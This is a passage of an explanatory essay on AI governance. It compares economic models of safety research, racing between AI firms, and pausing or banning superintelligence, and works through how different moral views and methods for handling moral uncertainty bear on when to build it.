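Binder's planner and Bostrom's both know how quickly safety research will lower the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) drops that assumption. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot overtake. The regulator has to set the rules before it learns how productive safety research is.

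The main figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. At full speed, companies would take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of irreversibly losing control along the way. Computing power would double every six months. Gan assumes that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk, and sets the ceiling at just under 5% a month for three leading companies together.

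Some of the risk comes from training stronger models, and some from running existing ones. Slowing down prolongs the risk from existing models without reducing the risk from training stronger ones, so it helps only if safety researchers make good use of the extra time.

Without any safety research, the risk from running the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months (18 + 12). If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises, whatever rules it writes.

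Gan also describes a plan that works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company does only safety research for the first year, then follows its original development schedule. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, the company can keep to that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. The total risk of catastrophe is 8% if productivity is at that minimum and 2% if it is as high as assumed. Customers lose all of the service's value for the first two years, and 13% of it over five years.

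Enforcing the ceiling can increase the total risk if safety research is much less productive than assumed. In one set of simulations where research was only a quarter as productive, the ceiling delayed development by 52 months and raised the total risk by 20 percentage points, because people were exposed to dangerous models for so long.

These results also bear on Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause at the end. In Gan's main case, a one-year pause for safety research works best at the beginning, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. That remains true even if improvements in models triple the productivity of research. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for stronger models, it is best to pause after nine months, but the risk is then 27%, only slightly below the 30% from pausing immediately. Bostrom, however, assumes a much larger burst of progress, in which the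 risk briefly falls more than 20 times as fast once the final system exists. The best time to pause depends on which assumption is closer to the truth.

Gan doesn't consider stopping for good, since every plan must reach the final stage, but the figures allow a rough estimate of the risk. The AI that exists at the start carries a risk of about 2.8% a year. If a ban stopped development there and people did no safety research, a catastrophe within 30 years would be more likely than not. If they kept up the usual amount of safety research on that AI, and it stayed equally effective, the total risk for all time would be 2.7%, close to the 2% risk of Gan's plan for building. An earlier ban would presumably leave people with less dangerous AI.

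### How a pause could become permanent

Bostrom warns that a short moratorium could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. In the second case, he compares people to someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water, since they may postpone the launch each time the date arrives.

The people in charge might also have a personal interest in waiting. If they are usually neither very old nor very sick, they can wait decades, and by the time they are old, younger people with the same interest will have replaced them. On Bostrom's own formula, though, this wouldn't delay the launch forever. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people with 60 years left should launch once it reaches 13%. There is a more serious problem if the risk is stuck at 20% but each new group of leaders expects it to start falling by 10% a year,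 because they will always plan to launch in about four years and never do it.

Much depends on who imposes the pause and why:

- If the leading company pauses on its own, the pause ends when a competitor catches up.
- If one government imposes a moratorium, it may last too long, especially if it results from a mass movement that has made the whole idea of superintelligence shameful. Bostrom thinks officials who pause for technical reasons would find it easier to stop.
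- If all countries agree to a prohibition and enforce it tightly, nobody anywhere can continue, so there is no outside pressure to lift it.

Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, so he worries most about a single dominant developer or an international body that can decide the timing as it likes. The Future of Life Institute's vague conditions for lifting its proposed prohibition would give such a body wide discretion. One remedy is an expiry date, which would require those who want to extend a ban to make the case again, but the ban could then expire before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely.

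A ban meant to last forever might still fail, for example if better chips and algorithms let people run a superintelligence on consumer hardware. Even if governments lifted the ban deliberately, developers might use the accumulated hardware and ideas to advance too suddenly for people to adapt. Bostrom also worries that national security exemptions would push the work into secret military projects. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could make people less willing to pause when it mattered.

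We can estimate how likely a pause can be to become permanent before it stops being worthwhile. In Bostrom's example with an initial risk of 50%, people now alive can expect 700 more years of life if someone launches superintelligence immediately, about 910 if they wait 9.4 years, and 40 if nobody ever launches it. They should accept the pause if the chance that it becomes permanent is below 24%. For Binder's planner, the limit is 17% if humanity is sure to die out without superintelligence, and 35% if humanity has a 50% chance of surviving without it.

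A 100-year ban would be permanent for almost everyone alive when it began, but a brief delay on the total view. People who agree on how long a ban is likely to last may therefore disagree about whether it amounts to "never".

### Nuclear power, supersonic flight and human cloning

People have sometimes held back a technology for decades. In 1978 Austrian voters narrowly rejected the opening of a completed nuclear power station, which has never operated. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum that followed the Chernobyl disaster, and its voters rejected a return to nuclear power in 2011. Italy's case shows that a single frightening event can influence policy for a generation. But these were national decisions about one way of making electricity, and other countries, such as France, kept using it.

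In 1973 American regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde crossed the Atlantic until 2003, but it was expensive to run, and no other supersonic airliner has replaced it. The ban had been in place for more than 50 years when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in 2025. It lasted partly because few people had much reason to fight it, so it is weaker evidence about how long restrictions would last on a technology that companies and armies badly want.

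Human cloning is the best example of a technology held back by stigma. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, yet there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Many countries ban human cloning, and most people find the idea repugnant even where the law is unclear. But cloning a person would bring little profit or military advantage, while superintelligence might bring a lot of both.

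Other pauses have ended quickly. In 1974 biologists called a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year, and the work resumed. The research was valuable, the halt was narrow, and the scientists who had asked for it wanted to continue. A pause in AI development might end the same way if it had clear safety conditions that developers could meet. None of these cases involved a global ban on something that could end disease or kill everyone, so they are weak evidence of how likely such a ban is to last.

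### Why actors may build what all would rather delay

Competition makes a permanent ban less likely, but it can also lead people to build superintelligence sooner than any of them wants. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an interview from January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said a pause would be very hard to enforce.

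In the model, each of two firms advances until it decides to stop, and it cannot restart. The risk of disaster lasts as long as either firm keeps advancing, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. In one example, disaster strikes after an average of one year of racing. A firm's own progress raises its profits by about 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by about 25%. The table gives the value to one firm in years of current profit, discounted at 10%.

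| What the firms do | Value to the firm |
| --- | --- |
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops but its rival never does | 0.7 |

Both firms would much rather stop together, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens should race too. If firms can see each other's decisions immediately, this problem disappears, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they take more than 15 years on average to find out, both may race until disaster.

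Firms may also doubt that their rival is rational enough to stop. When news takes two years on average, a firm should be willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is at least 17% likely to be rational. If both firms put the chance below about 9%, they will race until disaster. The required trust is this low only because disaster is so close in the example. Faster news can do harm at some levels of trust, because each firm may prefer to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

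In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show that firms may race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even if they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well "hope to be the one that wins" (University of Chicago, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*).

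As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and building AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. A firm with no rivals expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 from building, so it should not build. But if a rival is certain to build, staying out is worth −20, while joining the race with an even chance of winning is worth −16. Both firms therefore race, and each expects to lose 16, although neither would have lost anything if both had stayed out.

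*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for cases where competition makes firms invest as fast as possible despite an expected loss. Such competition destroys most of the option value of waiting, because a rival may win while a firm waits to learn more.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in no one's interest, not even the likely winner's, because it increases many risks and the first to build AGI might not gain lasting dominance. Racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but a developer can rarely be certain of that, and its own choices affect what the opponent does. In the invented example, even if the rival is certain to build if the firm does, the firm should stay out if there is more than a 20% chance that the rival would then stay out too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that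 a firm that can credibly commit to going more slowly may persuade its competitors to slow down too.

A pause is easier to agree to if it doesn't have to be permanent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the model, AI poses no risk as long as its capabilities stay within what safety research can handle. The leading firm may therefore wait for safety research to catch up and then continue, without any government forcing it to wait. Such a pause is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that breaks the agreement can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

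Firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so they will accept more danger than most people would. Suppose profits grow by 25% a year if both firms race, and by half that if they keep pace with safety research. Both firms then earn more by racing unless the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds about 12.5%.

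## One set of probabilities under different values

People who disagree about superintelligence usually differ over both facts and values, which makes their verdicts hard to compare. We can separate the two by fixing the facts and changing only the values. Suppose that:

- If people build superintelligence now, there is a 10% chance that it kills everyone.
- If they build it 30 years from now, the chance is 1%.
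- In the meantime, life and medicine go on roughly as today. About 30% of people now alive die during the 30 years, and there is a 2% chance that something other than AI destroys humanity.
- If nobody ever builds it, people now alive have 40 years left on average, and humanity has an even chance of reaching a full and good future by other means.

The 10% is within the range of researchers' estimates. The 1% is based on the assumption that safety research will go well. The first two rows of the table use Bostrom's models, and the next two use Jones's.

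| What matters | Break-even risk | Now or never | Now or in 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People now alive, every year equal | 97% | Now | Now |
| People now alive, 3% discount rate | 44% | Now | Now |
| Economic growth alone, gamma of 2 | 4.9% | Never | Later |
| Growth and halved mortality, gamma of 2 | 29% | Now | Now |
| Total view, AI successors worth nothing | 50% | Now | Later |
| Total view, AI successors worth 90% of a human future | Any | Now | Now, narrowly |
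| Preventing suffering above all | No number | Never, if building adds suffering | Later, if waiting prevents some |
| Consent | No number | Never, without consent | Later, if people come to agree |
| Human control as a strict condition | No number | Never, if people would lose control | Later, if they could then keep it |

In the first row, people now alive can expect 1,260 more years of life if someone builds superintelligence now, about 990 if someone builds it in 30 years, and 40 if nobody does. Waiting 30 years lowers the risk by nine percentage points, but far more people die during the wait than the lower risk saves.

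On the total view, those deaths matter little beside humanity's survival. Humanity has a 90% chance of a full future if people build now and a 97% chance if they wait (0.98 × 0.99). Under Binder's formula, the right time to launch is when the risk is about 1%. Binder writes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that he was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

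If AI successors are worth 90% of a human future, building now is worth 0.99 and waiting about 0.98. The other dangers then count for more than the danger from AI, because a pandemic or a war would leave no successors. Waiting is better if the successors are worth less than about 78% of a human future.

Someone who cares only about growth should not build now but should build later. In Jones's units, building now is worth about 308, never building 325, and building in 30 years 328. Building in 30 years is only slightly better than never building because people would already be 1.8 times as rich by then, so faster growth would add less to their lives. The break-even risk would have fallen from 4.9% to about 2.6%.

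The last three rows have no break-even risk, for different reasons. People who want above all to prevent suffering need the probability of a future full of misery rather than the probability of extinction. They may also accept the asymmetry between happy and miserable lives, which the philosopher Teruji Thomas explains is difficult to reconcile with expected value theory. For people who require consent, the limit depends on what people agree to. Scott Aaronson's personal limit of 2% would rule out building now and allow building later, but it binds nobody else. People who make human control a strict condition need the probability that humans keep control, but the 10% is only the probability that humans die.

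### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Fact or value | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk today is 3% instead of 10% | Fact | Growth alone now favours building now. On the total view, now and later are about equal. |
| The risk today is 99% | Fact | Never building beats building now in every row with a number, except with AI successors. |
| AI halves mortality as well as raising growth | Fact | "Never" becomes "now" on Jones's model. |
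| It takes 10 years, not 30, to reach a 1% risk | Fact | Waiting becomes better in every row with a number. |
| Gamma is 1.01 instead of 2 | Value | With growth alone, the break-even risk rises to 35%, so "never" becomes "now". |
| Future lives count as much as present ones | Value | "Now" becomes "later". |

People who consider only those now alive and people who hold the total view can agree on every fact and still disagree about a 30-year delay, because their values differ. But both should accept a 10-year delay. Only about 8% of people now alive would die in that time, and people now alive could expect about 1,290 more years, compared with 1,260 without the delay. The dispute therefore depends partly on how fast safety research can work. To cut the risk from 10% to 1% in 10 years, researchers would have to remove about a fifth of the remaining risk every year, compared with 7% a year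 over 30 years.

The choice between now and never depends less on whether future people count. People who count them and people who don't both prefer building now to never building if the risk is 10%, and both would prefer never building if it were 99%. Most of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Bostrom is therefore about facts. The dispute over gamma is harder to classify because it involves both people's values and guesses about life at enormous incomes.

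### A published calculation in favour of a pause

A supporter of PauseAI, a movement that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, published a calculation of this kind on LessWrong. It gives superintelligence a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if people delay it until 2100. The values are in dollars, and never building counts as zero:

| Outcome | Value |
| --- | --- |
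| Superintelligence by 2034 goes well | 10²⁶ |
| Superintelligence by 2100 goes well | 10²⁶ − 10²⁴ |
| Superintelligence goes badly | −10¹⁸ |

The loss of 10¹⁸ represents a trillion future lives at a million dollars each, and the loss of 10²⁴ represents 66 more years of disease, ageing and other suffering. Building by 2034 has an expected value of about 5 × 10²⁵, and waiting until 2100 has one of about 7 × 10²⁵. The supporter concludes that a pause is right and that no reasonable choice of numbers would change this.

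The same figures are a strong argument against a permanent ban. Never building is worth zero in this calculation, so building by 2034 would be better even with only a one in ten million chance of going well. Someone who accepts the calculation should want to wait but strongly oppose never building.

The claim that no reasonable numbers would change the verdict is also wrong, because the calculation assumes the total view or something close to it. On Bostrom's model, people alive in 2034 could expect 700 more years from a launch that year at a 50% risk, but only about 220 if they waited until 2100 for a 30% risk. Even a risk-free launch in 2100 would give them only about 300, because four-fifths of them would have died by then.

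One reader objected that civilisation might collapse permanently without superintelligence. The supporter doubted this would change the result, and for moderate risks that is correct. With the original numbers, waiting is still better unless the chance of such a collapse before 2100 is above about 28%.

The same reader thought that a universe run by AIs with strange goals might be worth a great deal, and the supporter agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. The reader valued such a universe at 100 to 1,100, and a wonderful human future at 1,000 to 1,100. At the midpoints of those ranges, the AIs' universe is worth 57% as much as the human future, and a pause is still better. With the supporter's numbers, that figure would have to exceed 95% for a pause to be worse. The reader also valued a universe of suffering at −10,000, which strengthens the case for a pause if, as the supporter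 assumed, waiting makes such a universe less likely.

### Following the likeliest view

Many people have to decide without being sure which values are right. Suppose someone divides their confidence among four views, as in the next table. Under each view, the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The scores for the first two views follow from the figures above. The scores for the other two are invented, on the assumptions that waiting prevents some suffering and that most people would eventually agree to a safe superintelligence.

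| View | Credence | Build now | Build in 30 years | Never build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People now alive | 40% | 1 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Total view | 35% | 0.85 | 1 | 0 |
| Preventing suffering | 15% | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Consent | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The simplest method is to follow the view one finds most likely. Here that is concern for people now alive, so under this method one should build now. The method requires no comparison between views, but its answer depends on how they are divided. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, divided equally between ten versions of it, and 10% confident in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism then has only 9%, so this person would follow egoism even if every version condemned what egoism recommends.

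The same thing can happen here if we split the first view into a version that discounts future years and one that doesn't, each with 20% credence. The total view then becomes the favourite and the verdict changes to building later, even though both versions of the first view still favour building now.

One can avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right. Building later has a 45% chance of being right (35 + 10), building now 40% and never building 15%. But this method ignores how much is at stake. Under it, someone who is 51% sure that an act is slightly better and 49% sure that it is monstrous should go ahead.

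### Maximising expected value across views

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, a method that takes the stakes into account. A person using it multiplies each option's value on each moral view by their credence in that view, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total.

This requires a common scale for the different views, and the choice of scale can reverse the verdict, just as different weights for suffering can. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that the choice of scale can also reverse the verdict for someone unsure whether to maximise average or total welfare.

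Sometimes the views themselves provide a common scale. A year of good life for someone now alive plausibly has the same value on the total view as on a view that counts only people now alive. On that scale, building now instead of in 30 years gains about 270 years for each of eight billion people, or roughly 2 trillion years, but lowers humanity's chance of survival by seven percentage points. If humanity would otherwise have 10¹⁶ lives of a century each on Earth, the expected loss is 7 × 10¹⁶ years, more than 30,000 times the gain. Someone unsure only between these two views should therefore wait even if their credence in the total view is one in 30,000. If humanity could fill the supercluster with 10³⁰ lives, a credence of one in 10¹⁸ would be enough.

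Greaves and Ord prove a general result of this kind. As the number of future lives grows, the method's recommendations increasingly match those of the total view, or of a variant that counts only welfare above some critical level. This happens however low one's credence in that view is, as long as it isn't zero. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who would reject the method for this reason, an objection much like the one about tiny probabilities of vast value. One of their cases is a risky action that makes present people better off but raises the chance of early extinction, which closely resembles building superintelligence now.

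Other views can have vast stakes too. Tarsney and Thomas show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that even average utilitarianism makes the size of the future important if enough beings exist whatever we do. Suppose 10²⁰ beings have an average welfare of 10, and we add 10¹⁶ lives with a welfare of 60. The average rises by about 0.005, and adding twice as many lives would raise it by about twice as much. An average utilitarian in such a world should therefore act almost like someone who subtracts 10 from each new life's welfare and adds up the results.

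Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that views which give more weight to suffering also have unlimited stakes. This matters for the choice between building later and never building. In the earlier example, success produces 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and never building produces neither. If the person has 35% credence in the total view and 15% in a suffering-focused view, and a unit of happiness is worth the same on both, never building is better when the second view gives suffering more than about 330 times the weight of happiness. The other half of the person's credence, in the interests of people now alive and in consent, hardly affects the answer.

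### Bargaining between views

We can ask what people with different moral views would agree to, instead of adding up values. In 2006, Bostrom suggested imagining a "moral parliament" in which each view has delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is to be right.

Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates negotiate as though a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives a small group some bargaining power, because it might win. The option with the most votes is actually chosen, so that an option almost everyone rejected can't win. Because the delegates are imaginary, we can assume they don't know this.

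With the credences in the table, 40 delegates would vote to build now, 45 to build later and 15 never to build. The delegates for people now alive would expect a score of 0.4 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.78 = 0.75 from the lottery, but 0.78 if everyone agreed to build later. Delegates who want to prevent suffering would go from 0.285 to 0.3, and the other two groups would gain much more. Everyone therefore does better by agreeing to wait. If the wait were long enough for more than about 35% of people now alive to die, their delegates would prefer the lottery and the deal would fail.

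Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. For each view, one takes how much better an option is than a starting point that represents a failure to agree. One raises that gain to the power of one's credence in the view, then multiplies the results:

(gain on view 1)^(credence in view 1) × (gain on view 2)^(credence in view 2) × …

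If the starting point is each view's worst option, building later gets 0.78^0.4 × 1^0.35 × 0.3^0.15 × 1^0.1, or about 0.76. Building now and never building both get zero, because each is the worst option on at least one view. The formula can be applied to lotteries between the options, but here no lottery does better than building later.

Multiplying each view's values by one's credence in it favours options that are fairly good on every view. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, one option is worth 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, another is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. The third has the highest expected value as long as one's credence in each view is between 30% and 70%. Building superintelligence later is a similar option, because it gives people now alive much of what they could gain, protects future generations, and leaves time to prevent suffering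 and seek consent.

If waiting were impossible, there would be no such compromise, and the formula would yield a lottery with a 75% chance of building now and a 25% chance of never building, matching the credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this feature dubious. People who want to divide their charitable giving between two causes would not usually be just as happy to toss a coin and give everything to one of them.

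The next table shows how confident one must be that only people now alive matter before each method stops recommending a 30-year wait. The other three credences stay in the same proportion to one another.

| Method | Credence needed in concern for people now alive |
| --- | --- |
| Follow the likeliest view | 37% |
| Choose the option most likely to be right | 43% |
| Maximise expected value, using the 0–1 scores | 60% |
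| Bargain, using Nash's formula | 64% |
| Maximise expected value, counting 10¹⁶ future lives | More than 99.99% |

When the credence is above 64%, the bargain includes some chance of building now, and that chance grows with the credence. It includes some chance of never building once the credence in preventing suffering exceeds about 29%. These thresholds also depend on the invented scores. If waiting did nothing to reduce suffering, its score of 0.3 would fall to zero, and the bargain would always include some chance of never building.

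Another problem, according to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, is that the answer can depend on whether delegates bargain over one decision or several together. A wider bargain might help, because delegates for people now alive could accept a longer wait in return for heavy spending on longevity medicine, and delegates who want to prevent suffering could accept superintelligence in return for strict protections for digital minds. But nobody can list every decision that belongs in the bargain. Newberry and Ord add that a moral parliament comparing options in pairs can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

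In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than the best version of maximising expected value. In the published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they leave open which approach is better.
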